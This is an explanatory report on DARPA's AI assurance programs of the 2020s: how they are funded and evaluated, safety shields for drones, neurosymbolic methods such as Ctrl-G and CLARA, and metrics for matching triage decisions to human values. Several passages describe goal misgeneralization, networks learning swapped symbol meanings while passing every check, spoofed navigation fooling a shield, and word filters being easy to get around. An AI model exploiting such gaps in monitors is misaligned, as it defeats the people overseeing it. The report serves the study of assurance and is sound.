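# DARPA's AI assurance programs of the 2020s as a source of support for alignment research

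## How DARPA funds research and what assurance means

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is the US military's agency for high-risk research. It was founded in 1958 in response to the Soviet launch of Sputnik the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021). DARPA still describes its mission as creating and preventing technological surprise. It is part of the Department of Defense, which now goes by the name Department of War. Its budget for fiscal 2026 is $4.322 billion, and the president has asked Congress for $5.039 billion for 2027. DARPA helped fund the development of stealth technology and the internet.

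About 70% of DARPA's programs involved AI, machine learning or autonomy in March 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). Since 2022, a group of these programs has worked on how to know in advance that an AI system will do what people rely on it to do. DARPA has funded work on learning systems with logical guarantees, mathematical limits on what models can do, AI that helps with pure mathematics, and AI that repairs software flaws. In June 2026, it and the National Science Foundation, which funds civilian science, launched AI Forge, a program on understanding and controlling the most advanced models. Much of this overlaps with AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims it should, including the question of whose aims those are. How far a defense agency can support alignment research depends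 on how it chooses projects and what it wants to be sure of.

### How a program runs

Every program has a program manager who, according to DARPA, defines it, sets its milestones and tracks the teams. Programs have a fixed term, and none starts until someone has answered eight questions drawn up by George Heilmeier, the agency's director from 1975 to 1977. The first question in DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* is "What are you trying to do?", to be answered without jargon. Others cover the limits of current practice, the risks, the cost and the time required, and the last is about the mid-term and final "exams". To answer that last question, a manager needs a hypothesis that could turn out false and a test that would show it.

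The AI Quantified program was based on the hypothesis, stated in DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), that mathematics, together with better measurement and modeling, can yield guaranteed statements about an AI system's capabilities. The program went through the usual steps, starting in June 2024 when DARPA published a solicitation, its public call for proposals. Applicants had three weeks to send a two-page abstract. Only those who got an encouraging reply could send a full proposal, which was due in mid-August and had to budget for work starting in January 2025.

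DARPA divides a program into technical areas and pays separate teams, which it calls performers, to work in each. In AI Quantified, one area derives the mathematics and the other tests it on real models at scale. No organization may work in both, so no team tests its own mathematics, and a government evaluation team helps design the tests. Within an area, DARPA often funds several teams with rival approaches to see which ones work, which *The DARPA Model* calls a "portfolio policy". The teams also meet and learn from one another.

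The work then runs in timed phases with numeric targets. AI Quantified has two 18-month phases, and each ends in an evaluation. Under one target, a method must use a model's results on some problems to predict the model's results on others to within 5% of the measured value. Between evaluations, the government team visits the funded research teams and holds a monthly call with each lead researcher.

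Evaluators are more independent in some programs than in others. In Assured Autonomy, an earlier program on vehicles with learned components, evaluation teams at Boeing, Northrop Grumman and an Army vehicle center led the collaborations with the researchers, according to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020). These teams supplied realistic vehicles and hard problems, but they also helped make the demonstrations succeed, so the results are weaker evidence than an independent test would provide.

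When a program's term ends, DARPA stops funding it and someone else has to put the results to use, a step DARPA calls transition. GARD, a program on inputs that deceive AI systems, is a typical case. The Pentagon requested $10 million for it in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025. By then DARPA had given some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which can adapt them for the rest of the department, and had also released tools to the public. Matt Turek, then deputy director of the DARPA office in charge, told DefenseScoop that the agency usually works "very early in the research pipeline". For alignment researchers, this means a few years of support, after which they need another funder or a customer, whether or not the problem is solved.

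### What the criteria reward

DARPA judged full proposals for AI Quantified on three criteria, in descending order of importance.

Scientific and technical merit comes first. To do well on it, a proposal needs a new and feasible approach and a team with the right experience, and applicants have to identify the main technical risks and explain how they will reduce them. The solicitation excludes research that mainly yields evolutionary improvements on existing practice, which puts careful incremental work, including much safety engineering, at a disadvantage.

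The second criterion is the contribution to DARPA's mission. Reviewers look for work that strengthens the technology base for national security and that the team can plausibly pass on to users. Here applicants have to make the mission-assurance argument, which is that research deserves defense money because it makes systems dependable on missions. The users can be the "research, industrial, and/or operational military communities", provided that US defense benefits, so a theorem about neural networks that other researchers take up could qualify even if it isn't meant for a particular vehicle or weapon. Reviewers also look at the intellectual property terms, because restrictive ones can keep the work from reaching users.

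Under the third criterion, cost realism, DARPA favors a budget that fits the work, not necessarily a low one. It warns that too much attention to cost can lead applicants to propose low-risk ideas and staff them with junior people, and it discourages both.

Reviewers assess each proposal against the criteria rather than ranking it against other proposals, though DARPA may not have enough money to fund every good one. The most restrictive step comes earlier, when the program manager defines the problem. Reviewers judge technical merit by how well a proposal addresses that problem, so the program won't fund even a brilliant proposal about a different alignment question.

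A research idea that fits no existing program could go to an office-wide solicitation. In May 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that the Information Innovation Office, which ran AI Quantified, was once again the Information Processing Techniques Office, a name from the agency's early decades. A spokesperson discussed the change with DefenseScoop (2026) a few days later. The same office therefore appears as the Information Innovation Office in documents from 2022 and 2024, and as the Information Processing Techniques Office in those from the summer of 2026.

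DARPA's *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* (2026), a call for proposals dated June 22, 2026, lists reducing the "risks of misalignment of machine actions and human interests" among the office's aims. Its fourth criterion for judging proposals, ahead of cost, is their plans for resilient software, preferably through formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for producing software along with machine-checkable evidence that it is correct. Before reviewers apply any of the criteria, they reject proposals with generic content "lacking mission-specific synthesis", which would probably rule out a general essay on the dangers of misaligned AI.

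The two calls also differ on secrecy. For AI Quantified, DARPA expected fundamental research, the kind that scientists ordinarily publish, and planned no restrictions on publication. DARPA's general policy, described in its *Structured for innovation*, also exempts such awards from export controls and citizenship requirements. Under the office-wide call, DARPA may fund both open and restricted work, and some of it may be classified.

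### What assurance covers and what alignment adds

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will behave as specified in its intended use. The specification is a precise statement of what the system must and must not do.

Take an invented case. A supply drone carries blood to a forward post, and it has orders to stay out of a zone around a village. "Stay out" is too vague to check. A usable specification would require that the distance *d* between the drone's true position *x(t)* and the zone *Z* never drops below 200 meters:

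*d(x(t), Z)* ≥ 200 m at every moment *t* from take-off to landing, in winds up to a stated limit.

If the drone can measure its position only to within 20 meters and needs 40 meters to turn away, its planned route has to stay 260 meters clear.

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is fit for a stated use. Here the main claim is that the drone is fit for supply flights in this region, and smaller claims hold it up:

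- The zone on the drone's map matches the one the commander drew. Someone compares the two before each flight.
- The position error stays under 20 meters. Flight tests in the region's terrain and weather support this.
- The route planner never returns a path closer than 260 meters. For conventional software, engineers may be able to prove this by formal verification, that is, with machine-checked mathematics.
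- A separate monitor turns the drone back if it drifts anyway. Engineers push the drone off course on purpose and watch.

The third claim is much harder to support if the planner is a neural network, and harder still if the network keeps learning. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* points out that older assurance methods assume a system stops changing once it is in service. The program instead proposed "continual assurance," in which engineers make a provisional judgment at design time, then monitor and update it while the system operates. In a test with Boeing, researchers put such monitors on a small aircraft taxiing along an airfield. DARPA reported that the safety software steered the plane around an obstacle when one appeared, and when something obscured the camera feed, stopped the plane until operations could safely resume.

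All of this concerns whether the machine obeys the rule. Alignment researchers also study whether it has learned the intended goal. Suppose the drone learned to navigate by trial and error in simulation, and the forbidden zone happened to cover houses on every training map. It may have learned to avoid houses rather than zones, and its behavior on those maps would look the same either way. A drone that had learned to avoid houses would fly straight across a zone that a commander drew over open farmland. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which a learned behavior that served the intended goal in training serves a different one in a new situation.

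Assurance can still help here, because the monitor would turn the drone back whatever it had learned. But a monitor enforces only the rules people thought to write, and a drone with the wrong goal can fail where no rule applies, for instance by refusing to land at a post among houses.

The rule itself may also be wrong. If the villagers have fled to a camp outside the zone, a drone that flies low over the camp still meets its specification, and the assurance case for it is sound. Somebody should have redrawn the zone, but it is an open question whether that decision belongs to the commander, the operator (the person or unit using the drone) or the people in the camp. No amount of testing the drone against its specification would lead anyone to ask that question.

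DARPA uses both a narrow and a broad notion of trust. In DARPA's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), a trustworthy system is one that withstands natural and hostile disturbances, is supported by an assurance framework, and is predictable "with respect to some specification". The definition leaves open which specification. In the same document, DARPA informally describes trust as confidence that a system can perform "an underspecified task". This is much harder to achieve, and it is close to alignment, because an operator wants the drone to act sensibly in situations its orders don't cover.

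Interpretability research explains a model's behavior from its internal workings or its observed actions, and it could help with both problems. An engineer might use it to find out whether the drone's route responds to the zone on the map or to how rooftops look, and could put the answer into the assurance case. But people can learn what a system will do without learning whether it is right. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek reported that radiologists in one study of software that detects collapsed lungs could predict the algorithm's output better than they could predict the condition.

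### History: what DARPA tried before 2022

Three earlier programs, all now completed, had worked on parts of this. Explainable AI, which ran from 2017 to 2021 according to XAITK, the site for the program's software toolkit, tried to help users understand and manage AI systems. Turek reported that across user studies with 12,700 participants, people preferred systems that gave explanations, but the explanations improved their work only when the task was hard enough, and the effort of interpreting them could make it worse. Such studies measure how people respond to an explanation, not whether it accurately describes what the network computes. GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) addressed tampered inputs, such as a sticker that makes a model mistake a tank for a school bus. Existing defenses worked only against particular attacks, according to DARPA's *GARD*, and the program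 produced a public testbed and toolbox for developing broader ones. It did not establish how well fielded systems would withstand attacks. In 2025 Nathaniel Bastian, who manages a later DARPA program called SABER, said there was still no well-developed way to assess AI already in use on the battlefield, and DARPA describes the security risks of such systems as "largely unknown". Assured Autonomy gave engineers verification tools, monitors and a framework for assurance cases, which helped them find defects in a learned component faster. But DARPA acknowledged that, as of 2022, the only way to repair a defect was to retrain the model, with no guarantee that this would work. Monitors kept a vehicle safe by switching it to a fallback, but repeated switching would prevent it from finishing its mission.

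## 2022 to 2026: learning systems with built-in logical rules (ANSR and CLARA)

Assured Autonomy had left engineers without a dependable way to repair a faulty learned component, and DARPA took up that problem in its next program, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR). In June 2022 the agency asked for neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks trained on data with explicit rules and logical reasoning. It hoped that systems with built-in rules would need their fallbacks less often, and that engineers could show in advance where it was safe to rely on them.

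### The case for combining the two

When DARPA (2022) announced the program, it argued that neural networks and hand-written rules have roughly opposite faults. Networks handle camera images and other messy data well, but they are opaque, they need a lot of data and computing power, and small disturbances can cause them to make mistakes. Engineers can inspect a set of rules line by line and often prove things about it, but rules work poorly with noisy data and in situations their writers did not foresee. In the solicitation, DARPA gave the example of Cyc, a long-running attempt to write down common sense, which contains millions of concepts and tens of millions of rules but is still inadequate for many real-world tasks.

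DARPA hypothesized that several of the networks' weaknesses arise because a network can't easily take in background knowledge and treats each set of data as unrelated to the others. Ordinary training doesn't teach it, for instance, that cars do not sit inside walls. A hybrid that could learn such facts, or start with them, should generalize better and also give engineers something to reason about. The solicitation sketched one way to train a hybrid as an example, but left teams free to use others. In this method, training adjusts the network's weights in the usual small steps, and in between, a search program builds the symbolic half of the system by looking for a combination of known building blocks, such as equations or short programs, that reproduces the data. The two halves then correct each other until the symbolic half stops changing.

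Some early evidence came from a 2020 paper that DARPA cited, *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, by Greg Anderson and colleagues. Its system learned to steer using small, readable programs and did not crash in an unfamiliar environment. In another project, researchers used symbolic reasoning to correct a network's mistakes about how objects were placed in a scene, and accuracy was 30 to 40% above the baseline in several cases.

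DARPA also argued in 2022 that industry's practice of building ever larger models was unsustainable, and that military users, who often have little data and no cloud computing, could not take the same approach. The first claim now looks wrong, because companies kept scaling and the models kept improving. But DARPA's main complaint, that models don't come with evidence about where they will make mistakes, still applies to larger models, even those that make fewer mistakes.

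### Teams, money and the test mission

ANSR defines trustworthiness by robustness, predictability and an assurance framework. DARPA conceded that this is hard to measure and chose to assess whether the system still performs acceptably when events depart from the plan, and how transparent and predictable the assurance evidence makes the system.

DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) named the teams in the program's four technical areas.

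| Technical area | Task | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms and architectures | Build the hybrid systems | UCLA, University of Central Florida, SRI International, Monash, Carnegie Mellon, Vanderbilt, UC Berkeley, Collins Aerospace |
| Specification and assurance | Prove that the systems meet their specifications, and estimate the risk where no proof is possible | SRI International, Vanderbilt, UC Berkeley, Collins Aerospace |
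| Platforms and demonstration | Supply the drone, the simulator and the test missions | Systems & Technology Research |
| Evaluation | Attack the assurance claims and measure performance | Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory |

Four organizations both build systems and assure them, a combination DARPA would later forbid in AI Quantified. The Johns Hopkins laboratory checks their work as a red team, a group paid to look for cases where the claims fail.

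DARPA asked the assurance teams to mark out an "assured region", the range of situations in which a proof holds, and to estimate the risk outside it so that operators know when they can no longer rely on the proof. Teams could also study how much relaxing the specification would enlarge the region.

ANSR's budget was about $47 million over four fiscal years: $9.6 million in 2023, $14 million in 2024, $19 million in 2025 and $4 million in 2026. These figures come from Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War*, which took them from the Pentagon's June 2025 budget book. The firm's analyst, Vincent Carchidi, attributed the 2026 drop to a reshuffling of budget lines and, probably, the program nearing its end. SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (DARPA)* gives the institute's share as $5.4 million, for a framework that combines large pretrained models with logic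 programming.

The test mission was reconnaissance over a crowded city. A soldier would mark an area, and a drone would explore it alone and map the friendly, hostile and neutral people and vehicles there. The drone would also carry an "effects payload", the military's term for weapons and other means of acting on a target, and a human would supervise their release. DARPA gave this as a reason for wanting strong guarantees. The program aimed for a tenfold improvement over current baselines and a loss of less than 5% when evaluators changed a scenario, for instance by altering which vehicles appeared and how they moved.

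DARPA planned to spend 18 months on separate parts of the mission, 15 on combining them and 15 on live exercises at military sites. In the first phase, teams working on flight decisions could assume that perception was perfect, and teams working on perception could assume that a human guided the drone safely.

### How a shield works

One way to make a learning system obey a rule is to add a shield, conventional software between the network and the controls. The shield blocks any action that would leave the system unable to keep the rule.

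The invented supply drone flies over a grid of five columns and five rows, counted from the southwest corner, and must not enter cell (4,3), the fourth column and third row. It can't hover, so at each step it flies one cell in the direction it faces. On arrival, it makes a quarter turn left or right or keeps its heading, as the network has commanded.

Engineers first write the rule in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The operator *G* means "always, from now on" and *F* means "at some point". Let *z* stand for "the drone is in the forbidden cell" and *p* for "the drone is at the post":

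- *G* ¬*z*: the drone is never in the forbidden cell.
- *F* *p*: the drone eventually reaches the post.

A shield can enforce *G* ¬*z* because any violation happens at a definite step. No finite flight violates *F* *p*, since the drone might still reach the post later. In practice, engineers would replace *F* *p* with a deadline, such as reaching the post within 20 steps.

Next, the engineers look for lost states, in which the drone has not yet broken the rule but can no longer avoid doing so. A state is a cell plus a heading. A drone at (3,3) facing east, for example, will enter the forbidden cell on its next step whatever the network commands. The same is true at (5,3) facing west, (4,2) facing north and (4,4) facing south. The engineers then check whether any other state leads to one of these four under all three commands. A drone at (2,3) facing east will move to (3,3), but it can turn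 when it gets there. No other state leads unavoidably to a lost one, so the search ends after one round. With wind or a heavier aircraft, it would take more rounds, and the lost states would spread outward from the forbidden cell.

In flight, the shield checks each command against the list. Suppose the drone is at (2,3) facing east, the post lies due east, and the network gives a 90% preference to flying straight, 6% to turning left and 4% to turning right. Flying straight would leave the drone at (3,3) facing east, a lost state, so the shield blocks that command and sends the left turn instead. The drone arrives at (3,3) facing north, flies on to (3,4), turns east there and goes around the post. At (3,4) the shield also blocks a right turn, which would leave the drone at (4,4) facing south.

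The drone starts in a state that is not lost. In every such state, at least one command leads to another state that is not lost, and the shield allows only those commands. This proves that the drone never enters (4,3).

This argument doesn't depend on the network, so it holds even for a badly trained one, and engineers can retrain the network without redoing the proof. The shield also changes only one command and then returns control to the network, whereas an emergency fallback would end the flight. But the shield doesn't make the drone good at its task. If the network keeps choosing a blocked route, the drone could circle until its battery runs out and still satisfy *G* ¬*z* the whole time.

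Real rules often include time limits. *Verification of Behavior Trees with Contingency Monitors*, a 2024 paper on the decision diagrams that steer many robots, bases its monitors on a temporal logic with clocks. In ANSR's test environment, an evaluator can close a street to the drone exactly while the car the drone is looking for drives down it.

### What ANSR-funded researchers found

The ANSR-funded result closest to a shield is *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024), which aims to make a language model obey rules such as "the phrase 'gets cold' must appear". It encodes the rule as a finite automaton, a small machine that reads the text word by word and moves between a few states: nothing found yet, just read "gets", phrase complete. A plain shield would block any word that made the last state unreachable.

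This keeps the rule and can ruin the text. Zhang and colleagues gave the example of a sentence that has to end with "in the park". A tool that only filters out impossible words produced a jumble about a suspect's silhouette with the phrase stuck on the end. Almost any opening leaves room to add the phrase later, so the filter had nothing to block until it was too late. Their own method, Ctrl-G, also looks at how likely the rule is to hold in the end:

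*P*(next word | text, rule) ∝ *P*(next word | text) × *P*(rule will hold | text, next word)

The first factor comes from the language model. Computing the second exactly would mean summing over exponentially many possible continuations, so the researchers trained a simpler statistical model, a hidden Markov model, to imitate the language model and computed the second factor from that. The simpler model passes through its hidden states one at a time, so a program can compute the sum step by step. Ctrl-G blocks any word for which the second factor is zero. A poor imitation can therefore make the text clumsier, but the text will still follow the rule.

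The researchers tested this on 800 story passages. The model had to continue a story or fill a gap, usually while including given phrases, keeping to a word count, or both. Human raters scored the writing without knowing the rules. Ctrl-G, running on a model with 7 billion parameters, followed the rules every time. GPT-4, with the rules in its instructions, followed them in 57% of continuations and 36% of insertions. Counting only passages that also got a decent score for quality, Ctrl-G succeeded on 92% of continuations and 79% of insertions, and GPT-4 on 56% and 24%. Raters scored GPT-4's continuations somewhat higher, at an average of 4.40 out of 5 against 4.08 for Ctrl-G's. These figures date from 2024, and newer models follow instructions better, but they still can't guarantee that every rule will be followed.

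*NEUSIS* (Cai, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) describes a complete search system for the drone mission, built at Monash University. In a simulated suburb 500 meters across, a drone has five minutes to find particular cars, such as a red SUV, while staying out of keep-out zones. Neural networks detect and classify the cars. A symbolic model of the world then discards impossible detections, such as a car inside a wall or high in the air, and combines repeated sightings into a more confident estimate. A rule-based planner decides which areas to search and for how long, and finds paths around obstacles and keep-out zones.

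The system found 61.8% of the targets. A baseline combining an off-the-shelf image model and an off-the-shelf planner, both originally picked for ANSR, found 29.6%. Replacing only the planner raised the baseline to 31.7%, replacing only the image model raised it to 36.2%, and replacing both raised it to 40.3%. The world model supplied the remaining 21 points. This is good evidence for ANSR's idea that background knowledge corrects some of the errors networks make. It is much weaker evidence about assurance, because Cai and colleagues scored targets found, accuracy of reports and search time, but not how often a drone entered a keep-out zone. They acknowledged that they tested only in simulation and that the system relies on accurate position and map data.

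Keno, Pioch and colleagues built the simulator, which they describe in *Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy* (2024). They generated more than 9,000 variations of the search missions for the program's first evaluation, with snow, fog, wind, foliage and camera noise. As the first phase allowed, they treated flight decisions and perception separately. For flight decisions, the simulator reported a target's true location as soon as the drone had it in view. For perception, it supplied a safe route that was certain to pass the target. Neither part had to handle the other's errors, which would be the most likely source of failure in a system with a provably safe planner. Keno and colleagues planned to combine the two parts later and then move to a physical drone.

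They described how that evaluation was set up but gave no scores. The program's web page, DARPA's *ANSR*, states the hypothesis but gives no results either. The last phase, which includes live exercises, was originally scheduled to end around the turn of 2027. For now, the public evidence consists of what individual teams have published, each on tasks that suited its own method. ANSR also paid for part of the work behind *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), a contest between tools that prove properties of neural networks, so some of its money went into methods that anyone can use.

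### CLARA: a proof for every answer

On February 10, 2026, DARPA's Defense Sciences Office called for proposals for Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA), a program built on much the same idea (Intelligence Community News, *DARPA seeks CLARA concepts*). Each project can get up to $2 million over a 15-month first phase and an optional 9-month second phase (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*). DARPA later moved the planned start to June 22 (DARPA, 2026).

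In *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, program manager Grosof (2026) defined verifiability as checking a system's outputs by proving them automatically. The shield's proof covers everything the drone will ever do, but only with respect to one rule, whereas a CLARA proof shows that a single conclusion follows from the system's facts and rules. A CLARA proof must also be readable by non-logicians. It is arranged in levels, so a reader can expand a step into smaller ones, with a limit of ten on each expansion.

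Grosof's model for this was a 2015 pilot on a US banking regulation, which he helped develop. With each answer, the software gave a proof that a compliance officer could follow. By his figures, it was about 1,000 times faster than the existing, essentially manual process and raised about a hundredth as many false alarms. Banking compliance is a relatively easy case, though, because the law is already written as rules and the software doesn't have to work out the facts from a camera image.

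The bigger change is that the reasoning is meant to happen inside the learned model. Grosof thinks tacking pieces of logic onto a learning system is not enough, and wants logic "throughout the guts of ML". DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) described the tacked-on approach as a learned model that sends requests to an outside reasoning program. CLARA's models are supposed to draw conclusions by logic from the first phase on, and also to learn by logic in the second.

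Grosof's example is DeepProbLog, a language for logic programs that contain neural networks. In its standard exercise, a network looks at two handwritten digits, and the only feedback it gets is their sum. The program combines the network's guesses with the rules of addition:

*P*(sum = 5) = Σ *P*(first digit = *a*) × *P*(second digit = 5 − *a*), for *a* from 0 to 5

If the right answer is 5, training adjusts the network to raise the probability of that answer, and the correction passes through the rule to the part that reads the digits. The network learns to recognize digits without anyone labeling them.

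The computation needed to reason with probabilities grows very fast as statements are added. A full table of probabilities for 600 yes-or-no statements has 2^600 entries, more than 10^180. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, 60 × 2^10 = 61,440 entries are enough. CLARA teams therefore have to show that computing time grows only as a polynomial in the amount of knowledge, first for drawing conclusions and later for training too. One questioner asked what happens when the groups aren't known beforehand. DARPA replied that learning them is one of the program's technical challenges, and that it did not agree that this would bring back exponential growth.

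DARPA also requires that a fully verifiable system make no more errors than the best existing one. Teams propose their own application and benchmark for this comparison, which independent evaluators then check. When another questioner worried that teams would tune their methods to the evaluators' scenarios, DARPA replied that most of the metrics use the teams' own domains. This is true, but it also lets a team choose a domain that suits logic-based methods.

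### What the proof leaves out

A proof of safety holds in practice only if the specification is right and the perception feeding it is accurate. Suppose someone jams the drone's navigation, so that it is at (2,3) on the grid, facing east, but the software places it one cell west, at (1,3). The shield allows the drone to fly straight because that looks harmless from (1,3). The drone is now at (3,3) facing east, a lost state, and its next step takes it into the forbidden cell, even though the shield's log would show every check passing.

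If the engineers know that the position can be off by one cell, they can also forbid the neighboring cells, as with the 260-meter margin for the drone's route. When a network mislabels an object in a camera image, there is often no such margin to add, because the error isn't a distance. One of the rules Grosof suggests for CLARA is not to attack a target too close to a school bus. Software can apply that rule perfectly and still fail if the network has labeled the bus a truck.

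Supporters of the neurosymbolic approach can fairly reply that rules improve perception as well as depend on it. The Monash system's world model removed impossible cars and found many more real ones. But this works only for errors that contradict the world model. It would not catch a bus mislabeled as a truck, since trucks use the same roads.

Another reply is to make the uncertainty explicit. A questioner told DARPA that logical reasoning over a network's outputs guarantees something only if the network's probabilities match real frequencies. The questioner also asked how probable it must be that terrorists are using a school before a school bus should be allowed inside an attack target. DARPA answered that CLARA is about conclusions that carry probabilities along with knowledge about those probabilities, such as upper and lower bounds. That is a sensible answer to the technical part of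 the question, but somebody still has to establish the bounds by testing, which leads to the statistical guarantees that AI Quantified aims to provide. How much risk to children is acceptable is a question about values that more logic won't settle.

A subtler problem is that a network trained through rules can learn the wrong meanings for its symbols and still get every answer right. Suppose a system has to judge whether two vehicles are on the same side, using the rule that they are on the same side if both are friendly or both are hostile. It is trained only on whether its final answer is right. A network that labels every friendly vehicle hostile and every hostile one friendly will get a perfect score, and each of its answers will come with a valid proof. This is close to goal misgeneralization. The error shows up only when someone uses the labels for something else, such as choosing a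 target. Checking a few labeled vehicles would reveal the swap in this case, but in a large system with many learned symbols, people would have to know which ones to check. When asked who is responsible for tying symbols to what they stand for, DARPA said only that the teams' techniques could address it.

DARPA acknowledged in the ANSR solicitation that rule sets are often incomplete and fall short in unanticipated situations. For CLARA, it told teams not to assume they would be given the rules and said that learning them from data was in scope. Learned rules help cover situations that written rules miss, but they also reproduce any errors in the cases they were learned from. The proof then shows only that an answer follows from those rules.

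The best argument for the approach at this point is that people can read such a rule. A commander who sees "avoid houses" where the order was "avoid the zone" can object before the drone takes off, and an engineer can change that line without touching the rest. Nobody can read or edit a network's weights this way. How well this works depends on whether people understand the explanations, and the Explainable AI studies give some reason to doubt that they do. DARPA does not expect CLARA's research teams to plan for studies with human subjects, so if anyone tests whether people understand the explanations, it will probably be the evaluators.

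Building rules into a system can also make it harder to prove that they hold. By Grosof's standard the shield is tacked on, and its proof is short because it doesn't depend on what the network has learned. A system with logic throughout can plan around a rule instead of being blocked by it, but the proof has to cover parts that change in training. An outside shield looks like the safer choice for a few rules that must never fail. Built-in logic has more to offer where the system has to weigh many pieces of knowledge and explain the result.

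### Large language models

Ctrl-G already guarantees that a language model's output follows a rule, and it avoids the perception problem entirely because the rule is about words, which software can check exactly. Software cannot check meaning in the same way. Zhang and colleagues suggested using their method to keep models from producing toxic text by ruling out a list of bad words and phrases, but word filters are easy to get around. A rule such as "do not explain how to make a poison" cannot be reduced to a finite list of forbidden phrases, and if a second network judges whether a text breaks the rule, the guarantee is only as good as that network. Even stating the rule formally is hard, a difficulty that also comes up in DARPA's work on proof assistants for mathematics.

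Rules about words can still improve reasoning a little. Zhang and colleagues took 293 school math problems on which their model had failed to use all the numbers given, and forced it to mention every number. Its accuracy on these problems rose by 3.4 percentage points, to 28.3%. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control*, a March 2026 paper, applies Ctrl-G during training to steer the kinds of reasoning that language and vision-language models try. In both cases, the constraint is meant to improve the model's performance and doesn't prove that its reasoning is correct.

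CLARA teams may use large language models, but DARPA provides neither the models nor access to them, and teams must pay for computing out of the same $2 million. They will probably work with small or openly available models. Carchidi, at Forecast International, saw ANSR as a sign that the commercial world's certainty about neural networks is unfounded, and thought DARPA was filling a gap that companies had left. The gap is real, but DARPA's funding shows only that it wants to fill it. The results so far don't show that neurosymbolic methods can do so for the most capable models.

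The shield may carry over best to AI agents, which are language models that act by issuing commands to other software. A program can check a rule about commands, such as "never delete a file outside this folder", as exactly as the drone's shield checks a turn. But an agent that obeyed this rule could still email the folder's contents to the wrong person, unless someone had anticipated that and written a rule against it.

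## 2022 to 2026: matching machine decisions to human values (In the Moment and ASIMOV)

In the Moment and ASIMOV make values a subject of research, whereas ANSR and CLARA rely on a person or training process to supply the right rule. DARPA announced In the Moment in March 2022, three months before it asked for ANSR proposals, to study decisions where experts disagree about what the right rule would be. The program investigates whether an algorithm can decide as a particular person would, and whether people are then more willing to let it make decisions. ASIMOV, which followed in 2024, tries to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is for an autonomous weapon and how ready the weapon is to handle it.

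### Decisions with no agreed answer

In the Moment began with triage, deciding which casualties to treat first. Two equally experienced medics may disagree about whether to use the last units of blood on the most badly wounded soldier or on three others who are more likely to live. Engineers usually test an AI system by scoring it against correct answers, but nobody can supply correct answers for decisions like this.

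DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) describes an approach borrowed from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about where an organ ends on a scan, so researchers compare a program's boundary with the spread of boundaries that experts draw. If its boundaries stay within that spread over many trials, its performance counts as comparable to a human's. Turek, who managed In the Moment at its launch, wanted to place an algorithm's decisions within a spread of human decisions in the same way. He also objected to building in one fixed set of values, because combat and what commanders want both change quickly.

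Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defined trust narrowly, as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to an algorithm. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, quoted the program's call for algorithms that can take on "human-off-the-loop" decisions, which no person reviews first. Turek also expected semi-automated uses in which people could override the algorithm.

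DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) lists the teams. Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology measure how people decide, Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research build the algorithms, and CACI runs the evaluation. A University of Maryland laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses handle policy and bring in specialists in ethics and law. Kitware's *When Resources Are Limited and Stakes Are High* puts the value of its contract at $11.5 million.

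### From a medic's choices to a score

Measurement starts with short scenarios that force a choice. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes two of the attributes measured. One is a preference for saving as many lives as possible. A medic who scores high treats several moderately wounded people, while one who scores low treats the person in the worst condition, even if fewer people survive. The other is a preference for treating patients who will probably function well afterwards.

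Because no one answers every scenario the same way, Cohn and colleagues represented each person's answers as a probability distribution, which shows how often the person's choices fall at each level of an attribute. They had first tried single numbers, but most alignment scores then fell between 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1, even for AI decisions they had written to match the target perfectly.

They then compared the person's curve, *P*, with the AI's, *Q*, using a standard measure called Jensen-Shannon divergence:

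JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*), where *M* = ½(*P* + *Q*)

Here KL(*P* ‖ *M*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log₂(*P*(*x*)/*M*(*x*)), which measures how far *P* is from the average of the two curves. The result is 0 for identical curves and 1 for curves that don't overlap.

Suppose, to simplify, that each scenario has only two answers and a medic saves the larger group 80% of the time. An AI that does so 70% of the time diverges from the medic by about 0.01, while one that does so 20% of the time diverges by about 0.28.

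This measure compares how often the medic and the AI make each choice, but not whether they make it in the same scenarios. Over ten scenarios, each might save the larger group eight times, but the medic's two exceptions might be in different scenarios from the AI's. Their divergence would then be zero even though they disagreed in four of the ten scenarios. If the medic had good reasons for those two exceptions, the AI's choices would not reflect those reasons.

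To tune an algorithm, researchers need scenarios in which they know which attribute each answer reflects. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), by Brian Hu and colleagues, supplied triage questions with answers labeled as high or low on an attribute such as risk aversion. A language model is given a target and has to pick the answer that fits it. *ALIGN* (2025) puts the target in the model's instructions. In one of its scenarios, a thief and a person who tried to stop the theft are both injured, the thief more severely. The untuned model treats the thief first. After researchers set the attribute "moral desert" to high, the model treated the other person first, on the ground that this person had more "moral merit".

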